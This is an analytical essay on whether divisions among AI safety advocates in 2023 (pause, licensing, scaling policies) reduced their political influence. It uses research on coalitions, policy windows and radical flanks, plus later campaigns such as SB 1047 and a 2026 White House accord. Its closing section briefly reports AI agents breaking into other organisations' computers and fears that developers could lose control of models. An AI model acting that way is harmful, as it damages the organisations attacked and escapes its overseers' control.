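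Who agrees may matter as much. *When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) covers 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. On issues that many lobbyists were working on, coalitions that combined different kinds of interest groups, such as businesses and charities, were more likely to get what they wanted than coalitions of similar groups. Junk argues that when an issue is prominent, politicians fear the consequences of deciding without broad support, and an alliance of unlikely partners shows them that the support exists. On obscure issues, diverse coalitions did worse. Working with unfamiliar groups takes effort, and there was less to gain from it.

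American evidence conflicts with part of this. Maraam Dwidar analysed comments that organisations jointly signed on nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. According to the Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), she found that agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different types of organisation, but that coalitions had more influence when an issue was less prominent. The settings may explain the difference, because officials writing a technical rule have less reason than elected politicians to worry about headlines, and may be freer to accept good advice when the rule is obscure. Senators in 2023 were more like Junk's policymakers in their exposure to public attention.

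If so, a joint campaign by AI companies and their critics could have been valuable, since AI was about as prominent as a policy issue can be. But the diverse coalitions in these studies agreed on a policy, so the studies support uniting people with different interests behind one demand, not making several rival demands. The extinction statement had diverse signatories but proposed no policy. Junk's result applies to 2023 only if Altman and the pause campaigners would both have signed some demand strong enough to be worth having. Researchers can study only the coalitions that formed, and coalitions form more easily around demands that require little sacrifice from any member.

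The advocates would also have needed to want allies outside the movement. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 essay on the EA Forum, claims that almost no major AI safety organisation had done any coalition-building or activism, and that until recently PauseAI was the only exception the writer knew of. This is one insider's impression, but if it is roughly right, the advocates lacked alliances with unions, consumer groups and the like as well as agreement among themselves, and it would be hard to separate the effects of the two.

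Even a good coalition usually needs a long time to change policy. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and his co-authors, followed 98 issues in Washington and found that on about 60% of them, lobbying had not changed policy after four years. Defenders of existing policy have an advantage because a change must get through every stage, and they need only block it at one. Even a united movement would therefore probably not have won a federal law on frontier models by the end of 2023, so the lack of one is little evidence of whether division did any harm.

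### Having a proposal ready

Some campaigners do get a law quickly, and the usual explanation comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on interviews with people in and around the American government who worked on health and transport in the late 1970s. Kingdon thought three things develop more or less independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood changes with elections and public opinion. When all three come together, a policy window opens, and someone who already has a proposal can present it as a solution to the problem and get it adopted. Windows soon close, because attention moves on or officials feel they have already done something.

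On this account, a movement has to draft its proposals early. Specialists spend years discussing an idea before politicians take it up, and most ideas do not survive. A proposal has a better chance if it looks technically feasible, fits the values of the people who must accept it, and doesn't cost too much. Someone also has to be willing to put time and reputation into promoting it.

Unity and readiness are different things, though. Thousands of people could unite behind a six-month pause without any of them having written down which training runs it covered or how to check compliance. Two lawyers with a finished bill could be ready when a policy window opened, even if the rest of the movement disliked the bill. The specialists Kingdon describes disagree with each other all the time, and officials choose among their proposals. Disagreement would hurt only if it kept everyone from finishing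 a proposal, or if advocates of one plan stopped another that was about to pass.

The argument from readiness holds only if two things were true in 2023. The window had to be open for a law on frontier models, not just for hearings about one, and the advocates had to lack a finished text because they disagreed, rather than because they were few, new to politics and surprised by the attention. Kingdon's theory is not much help in checking the first condition. A window is easy to identify after a law has passed, but when nothing passes, one can always say either that the window was shut or that nobody was ready.

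PauseAI makes a similar argument in its 2026 fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. It argues that a movement must already have the capacity to turn a sudden opportunity into political change when the opportunity arrives. PauseAI has a financial reason to argue this, as its funds were due to run out in October 2026, but an organisation can hardly recruit and train volunteers in the few weeks when Congress is interested.

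AI moves so fast that specific demands prepared early can soon go out of date. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht warned against tying a movement to such demands, such as a pause at GPT-4's level or a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. A movement that had united early behind either threshold would have had to renegotiate it within a couple of years. Several groups with different proposals are at least less likely to all make the same mistake.

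### When extremists help moderates

Division might even have been useful. Elmore and the anonymous researcher in the pause debate both thought activists could play "bad cop" while moderates negotiated. Sociologists call the effect of a movement's extreme wing on its moderate wing a radical flank effect, and it can help or hurt the moderates.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how a radical flank affects support for moderate factions in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about an activist group that used either peaceful or aggressive tactics and had either a moderate or an extreme agenda. They then read about a second, moderate group, described the same way to everyone, and said how much they supported it.

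In the animal rights experiment, the aggressive activists blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over meat lorries. In the climate experiment, they damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group was higher when people read about these tactics than when they read about peaceful ones. It was 5.25 compared with 5.01 in the first experiment and, on a different scale, 73.2 compared with 69.3 in the second. Both differences are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. The moderates looked less radical by comparison, and people identified with them more.

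An extreme agenda made no measurable difference to support for the moderate group in either experiment. In the climate experiment, the moderate agenda was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the extreme one was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. An extreme agenda did reduce support for the group that proposed it. In the animal rights experiment, average support was 2.53 for a group that wanted people to stop eating animals altogether, compared with 4.46 for one that wanted better conditions on farms.

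The radicals of 2023 were mostly radical in their demands, not their tactics, which were articles, open letters and some small protests. If these results carry over, Yudkowsky's call for a total stop would have put people off Yudkowsky without making Altman's licensing proposal more popular. Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes is harder to classify, because he was asking governments to use force, which is a demand, but many readers took it as a call for violence, which is closer to a tactic.

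Simpson and colleagues pointed out that their design favoured a positive effect, because people read about the two groups one after the other. With a longer gap, readers might remember only that the movement included some alarming people. Opponents can also persuade the public that the two groups are the same. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports less consistent results from two smaller experiments. In one, with 485 participants and a British campaign about sustainable university catering, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the other, with 455 participants and an American campaign against fracking, its only effect was to lower support for the radicals.

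The strength of a movement's radical groups may also matter. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference abstract, argues that weak radical groups make the movement's centre look moderate, while strong ones damage its credibility and confuse its message. The pause campaigners may not have been the weak wing in 2023. Their letter was public before Altman asked senators for licences, and some 30,000 people signed it.

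These experiments all measured the opinions of ordinary people, but the bad cop works by making a company or a minister prefer a deal with moderates to more trouble from radicals. For that to have happened in 2023, the radicals would have needed some way to cause trouble, and the moderates would have needed a specific deal to offer.

### Research on AI campaigns

Researchers have begun to study AI campaigns, but so far they have mostly tested messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that there is little strong evidence that prominent warnings since ChatGPT's release have made the public more interested in regulating AI. It also argues that talking to people directly about extinction may not be a viable way to mobilise them.

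Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, who each read about one of several harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. Extinction was the least mobilising, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* on the EA Forum. The trial compared subjects to campaign on. Neither it nor any of the other work on AI advocacy described here tested whether people respond better to one demand than to several. Social Change Lab wrote in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, an application for funding, that AI advocates would continue to lack empirical evidence about strategy if its project failed.

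Cathy Rogers co-wrote a 2025 report on AI activism for the same group. She told Transformer, for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that climate campaigners can use very different tactics, from blocking roads to buying shares in energy companies, because they agree on the goal of slowing and reversing global warming. Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads, was unpopular and did not consider its campaign a success. But Rogers's group credits the protests with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, after which more moderate organisations won policy changes.

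That is how people who study and advise movements interpret one campaign, and other things may have helped the moderates. Their interpretation also suggests that a movement can manage without a single demand if it has a single goal. In a 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence, Rogers, a member of Social Change Lab, wrote that AI activism lacked a single goal because the protests were scattered and each dealt with a particular harm. She was unsure whether campaigners on issues as different as extinction, copyright and jobs could ever agree on one, though she thought regular meetings might help.

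The narrower group of AI safety advocates did share a goal in 2023, which was to prevent extinction, and hundreds of them signed a one-sentence statement of it. But extinction was the subject that did least to make the British adults in the 2026 trial want to act.

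## Whether division cost the advocates influence in 2023

In 2023 AI safety advocates agreed that AI was dangerous but disagreed about what to do. This disagreement cost them influence only if lawmakers wanted a specific proposal, advocates brought them conflicting ones, and the conflict changed what lawmakers did. There is good evidence that lawmakers wanted a proposal. Advocates did disagree, but less of their disagreement reached Congress than a reader of LessWrong might suppose, and there is almost no evidence that it changed a decision.

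### The bill that staffers asked for

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes in unusual detail what congressional offices wanted in 2023. Orpheus, a pseudonymous policy researcher working with the Center for AI Safety, had between 50 and 70 meetings with staffers in May and June. Most staffers had been too busy to learn much about AI and were glad to meet someone who could explain it. Many asked whether he had draft legislation for the licensing system he was describing, meaning a short text written like a bill. Instead, he had a response to a federal agency's request for comments, and that response grew to more than 20 pages. He said afterwards that he should have brought a draft bill, and that he should have brought a one-page summary from the start.

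Offices were interested, but few were ready to act. About one in ten was thinking of introducing AI legislation or taking a leading role in someone else's. Orpheus counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to advance a bill.

Some commenters on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* tried to explain why the field had so little to offer. One wrote that until recently people in AI governance had made very few requests of government. This commenter thought they knew of someone who had been gaining influence in government but left to do research because the field had nothing to ask for. Another thought most published proposals were still headings, such as "licensing", and nowhere near the text of a bill. A third, who had tried policy work in Washington in 2018, said staffers get annoyed when someone brings them an unfamiliar problem and expects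 them to solve it.

The advocates were unprepared, but their disagreement explains this only if it stopped somebody from drafting a bill. Orpheus described a different obstacle, the fear that clumsy newcomers would damage the cause. Before going to Washington, he asked other people in AI governance for advice and found that the vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer. One fairly prominent person told him not to go. Orpheus thought this caution had slowed new policy work considerably. It would have kept people away from Congress whichever policy they favoured.

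### How much the proposals conflicted

Experts agreed more about what companies should do than the public arguments suggested. In May 2023 Jonas Schuett and his colleagues published *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a survey sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 of whom replied. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. About 98% agreed at least somewhat that companies should assess a model's risks before release, test it for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders audit it, restrict how people use it, and have people try to break its safeguards. Respondents also agreed, on average, that a company should pause development if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which is the central idea of a scaling policy.

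The sample was small, and the researchers chose whom to invite. The statements were about good conduct by companies, so someone could agree with all 50 and still oppose a licensing agency or think that training should stop at once. Still, the survey suggests that advocates could have united behind a law requiring tests and outside audits, but would have had much more trouble uniting behind one that set rules for who may train a large model.

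The staffers Orpheus met also did not seem troubled by competing proposals. They asked how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China, and some asked about deepfakes. None of the questions he lists was about which AI safety group to believe.

Orpheus nevertheless wanted advocates to coordinate around specific policies. He thought caring about extinction was no longer enough, and that people should say which measures they supported. But he warned that badly run coordination can leave everyone waiting for a consensus that never comes, which would suit companies that wanted to continue without regulation. The head of a French think tank made a stronger case for unity in a 2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The writer observed that researchers value new ideas, but officials are more likely to act when several people independently ask for the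 same thing.

Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, described how division could do harm. Most congressional offices want to support a bill only if it has a good chance of passing, so one of the questions his group heard most often was what some other group thought of its policy. A staffer who heard about licensing from one advocate might call a second and be told that licences made reckless training look respectable. This is probably the most plausible version of the claim that division cost the advocates influence. But Green-Lowe did not describe a case in which this happened, and the other groups he kept in touch with included industry, academics, open-source developers and copyright owners, whose objections would have mattered even if every AI safety group had agreed.

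Green-Lowe's own example of lost support was a 2024 bill that other groups did not endorse, although no rival AI safety proposal was competing with it. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act would have provided $5 million to develop identity checks on people who order synthetic DNA, so that terrorists could not buy the ingredients of a weapon designed with AI. The Center for AI Policy was the only organisation listed as endorsing it. Green-Lowe thought Congress took the lack of other endorsements as a sign that experts did not consider the risk important.

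There is also some testimony that opponents exploited the split. Leahy and Alfour complained that people used scaling policies to dismiss their call for a stop, though both had a stake in the dispute. Opponents could also use agreement against the advocates. Anton Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, noted that when advocates wanted the same testing requirements as leading developers, critics accused them of helping those companies capture their regulators. Uniting more closely with Altman and Amodei would have strengthened that accusation.

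Unity can also weaken a message. The head of the French think tank described how about ten civil society organisations, most of which had called for limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. They feared that officials who doubted a particular risk would dismiss the whole submission, so the final text named no specific risk. The think tank spent two weeks deciding, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. The 2023 extinction statement, by contrast, named the risk but proposed no remedy.

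### Too few people to carry a proposal

In 2025 Green-Lowe offered a different explanation, that the movement had plenty of good ideas but too few people to take them to Congress. From job titles on public websites and LinkedIn, he estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Many researchers also talk to officials, but the ratio was still almost three to one after he made a generous allowance for this. A former member of his staff thought five to one was more realistic, according to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*.

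Green-Lowe also listed eleven "orphaned" policies, which people had proposed but, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out in enough detail. For example, researchers suggested in 2021 that the government promise not to prosecute AI companies under competition law for meeting to agree on minimum safety standards. Four years later, nobody had drafted the letter for an official to sign. Others had suggested a hotline for AI emergencies, like the Cold War link between Washington and Moscow, without a detailed plan for who would answer it or what they could do. The list also included compulsory insurance, monitoring of computing power, and visas for foreign researchers.

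These policies had potential supporters but mostly lacked people to draft them. Advocates of a pause and advocates of licensing had no obvious reason to fight over a hotline, for example. Some of the eleven policies may have deserved neglect, since one reader thought only four were clearly good. But Green-Lowe also complained that the field had no process for comparing ideas, choosing a few and writing them up as legislation. This complaint overlaps with the claim about division, because a movement that cannot agree will find it hard to choose. Green-Lowe had tried to coordinate American advocates and found that it helped only somewhat, because the groups had different funders, principles and interests.

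Green-Lowe's estimate describes 2025, and he was trying to raise money for an advocacy group. The shortage was probably worse in 2023, though. His organisation began that June with four volunteers who had no political experience. It made its first professional hires in the winter and published its model bill in April 2024, seven months after Blumenthal and Hawley's outline. According to Green-Lowe, the senators never turned the outline itself into a bill. Nothing suggests that the volunteers were slow because the pause campaigners or ARC Evals opposed them.

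Drafting the bill also raised questions that the public dispute over whether scaling policies were honest had not addressed. Staffers often asked which department should house the new office. Green-Lowe's team found that the government's standards institute did not make regulations or want to enforce any, and concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office.

By the time of his appeal, the group had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices had accepted its edits to their bills. None of those bills passed. The group then ran out of money and closed. The former staff member partly blamed the funders, who demanded more of advocacy groups than seemed reasonable and gave them less than 3% of all AI safety spending. Some funders worried that one group would use up policymakers' time for the subject. The group had also hired too quickly and lacked technical expertise,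 and its staff disagreed about strategy. Two founding members left early, and the staff member thought the disagreement had made the group less effective. This is clearer evidence of harm from division than anything from the hearings, but the division was inside one organisation, as in the splits Gamson studied.

Disagreement can also waste effort by leading people to work on the wrong proposal. One critic of scaling policies has since argued that the policies, and the tests they depend on, drew talented people away from talking to policymakers. The critic first suggested that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 had focused on the company's scaling policy, then reduced the estimate to 15% or 20%. A defender answered that interest in testing had come before the policies, and that there had never been a promising way to get a pause. If the critic is right, division did harm the movement,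 but most of the harm came after 2023.

### What governments took up

Governments acted on some of what the advocates wanted. Blumenthal and Hawley included licensing in their outline, the British government asked companies for their safety policies, and the White House took up the idea of a compute threshold. According to *High Anx-AI-ety*, a review of the year's AI news, the United States passed no national AI law, but the White House worked with large AI companies on their voluntary commitments and the executive order of 30 October.

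That order, number 14110, went furthest in practice. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. Besides reporting training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, developers had to tell the government how they protected the resulting weights and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ FLOP. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At its rated speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in about twelve days.

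The order gave officials information they would need for a licensing system or a compute cap, but no power to refuse permission. Supporters of all three demands could find something useful in it. It was easy to cancel, and President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Green-Lowe's group focused on Congress because a law would have lasted longer.

Each of these governments chose measures it already had the power to take. Biden could require reports under an existing law, British ministers could send companies a letter, and the senators could publish an outline without a vote. A licensing agency would have needed an act of Congress, and a global compute cap would have needed a treaty. How hard each measure was to adopt explains the choices at least as well as the advocates' disagreement does.

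No government adopted the pause. When the six months ran out in September 2023, Aguirre told Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the companies' voluntary commitments were "not nearly up to the task", and hoped for American legislation in 2024. He cited China, which required companies to get approval before releasing products such as chatbots, as proof that governments could slow a release if they wanted to. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter's writers had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. In May 2024 a columnist who had opposed the letter wrote in The Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024) that the safety movement had probably peaked with it. By then Schumer's working group had published its guidance, which included a lot of federal support for AI research and development.

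If Hoffman's criticism is right, it counts against the pause campaigners, but it doesn't show that their letter hurt anyone else. Altman, who had not signed the letter, got a friendly hearing two months after it appeared.

### Timing, gridlock and lobbying

Leicht was more critical of the movement's strategy, writing in 2024 that the policy window had been too small for what advocates tried to achieve. They wanted to regulate systems that did not exist yet, so the burdens would come immediately and the benefits later, if at all. To justify strict rules they had to describe frightening possibilities, and some officials came to expect AI to help make biological weapons sooner than the evidence supported. When later evidence suggested that current models posed limited biological risks, advocates who had emphasised this danger lost credibility. Leicht thought they should have used the window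 to build public institutions with technical expertise, such as the British and American AI safety institutes, which provoked far less opposition.

In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht also explained why the advocates' 2023 methods had worked for a time. Politicians knew they did not understand AI, and famous experts could explain it to them and recommend caution in the same meeting. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent advocates repeatedly before his government founded its safety institute and held the Bletchley summit. Advocates achieved this while still arguing about the pause and licensing. Later, politicians thought they understood AI, and many Republicans saw safety policy as a Democratic cause. Voters told pollsters they supported regulation but cared more about other issues.

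Leicht criticised some of the movement's public campaigners for failing to keep to a coherent message, which is the nearest he came to blaming division. But his overall argument suggests that uniting behind a stricter demand would have made things worse by provoking opponents sooner. The one exception he accepted was that advocates should have pushed harder if they believed 2023 was their only chance.

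Advocates also had poor prospects in Congress, whatever they asked for. Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans the House, so a bill needed support from both parties. Orpheus came to think that trying to pass a law usually leads to nothing. Green-Lowe called the Congress of 2023 and 2024 historically slow and unproductive. On this account, agreeing on a single demand would have helped only if that demand was popular enough to pass anyway.

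Company lobbying is another possible explanation. The clearest figures are from Europe, where senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, including 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The head of the French think tank cited these figures, which come from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The European Union still passed its AI Act, so this kind of access does not always prevent a law, though it may well change what the law says.

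### Later campaigns with one demand

Advocates mostly wanted the same thing in several later campaigns. If division was their main problem in 2023, they should have done better in those.

| Campaign | Shared demand | How united | Result | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety plans, audits and liability for the largest models | Leading scientists and safety groups agreed; companies split | Passed the legislature, vetoed | Organised industry opposition |
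| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Much the same supporters, with Anthropic's endorsement | Signed | A milder bill, based partly on advice the governor had requested |
| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Removal of the ban | Very united, with many allies outside AI safety | Removed by 99 votes to 1 | Senators needed only to preserve existing powers |
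| Calls to pace AI, 2026 | A slower, better supervised race | Heads of several leading companies agreed in principle | A voluntary accord | Serious incidents that summer |

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut a model down in an emergency, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, and an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. It was moderate by the pause campaign's standards and far more specific than anything advocates had given the Senate in 2023.

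The companies did not unite behind the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed it and said that rules of this kind should come from the federal government, which was consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency. According to Leicht, academics who favoured open-source AI and smaller companies kept opposing the bill even after its sponsors made substantial concessions. He expected these opponents to be more effective next time because they now knew one another and had tested their arguments.

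The bill passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He said it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Advocates would have faced the same objection if they had united in 2023 behind a federal law with a compute threshold. The campaign is evidence that a fairly united movement with a finished bill can get it through a legislature, but Democrats controlled both houses in California, which made passage much easier than it would have been in Washington.

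The next year, state senator Scott Wiener returned with SB 53, and Governor Newsom, who had vetoed his earlier bill, signed it. The advocates were about as united as before, so unity cannot explain the difference. They gained a law by asking for less. The new bill did not require outside audits or an emergency shutdown, or make developers liable for catastrophes. It also drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto, and industry opposed it less strongly.

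The advocates did best in Congress when they were trying to block legislation. In the spring of 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. AI safety groups opposed the ban, along with child protection campaigners, musicians, state attorneys general and several Republican governors. After a compromise to shorten the ban to five years failed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill.

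These allies had very different ideas about what states should do with their powers. A parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about extinction could ask a senator for the same vote without agreeing on any law. The result therefore supports the idea that one clear demand helps, but mainly when the demand is to keep things as they are. The victory was also incomplete, because that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

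By September 2026 the danger was easier to see. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported that members of both parties were proposing ideas for AI policy amid growing concern that developers might lose control of their models. On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the frontier needed to be paced and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote that "Dario is right".

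This was a large change from 2023, when Altman argued before the Senate against a pause and Amodei called one an extreme position. It still fell short of agreement on a policy. "Pace" did not specify a speed, a compute limit or a condition for stopping, while MIRI and PauseAI had been campaigning for a halt. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down at all.

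On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the firms to police themselves. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Zuckerberg had doubted the need for a slowdown, but Meta was able to sign because the promises concern supervision and do not limit training. Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI.

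The accord came only 17 days after Amodei's essay and followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, so it is hard to tell how much the company heads' agreement contributed. The heads had more money, fame and access to the president than the advocates of 2023, and the public had fresh evidence of danger. Even so, they got only a promise that any of the six companies can break.
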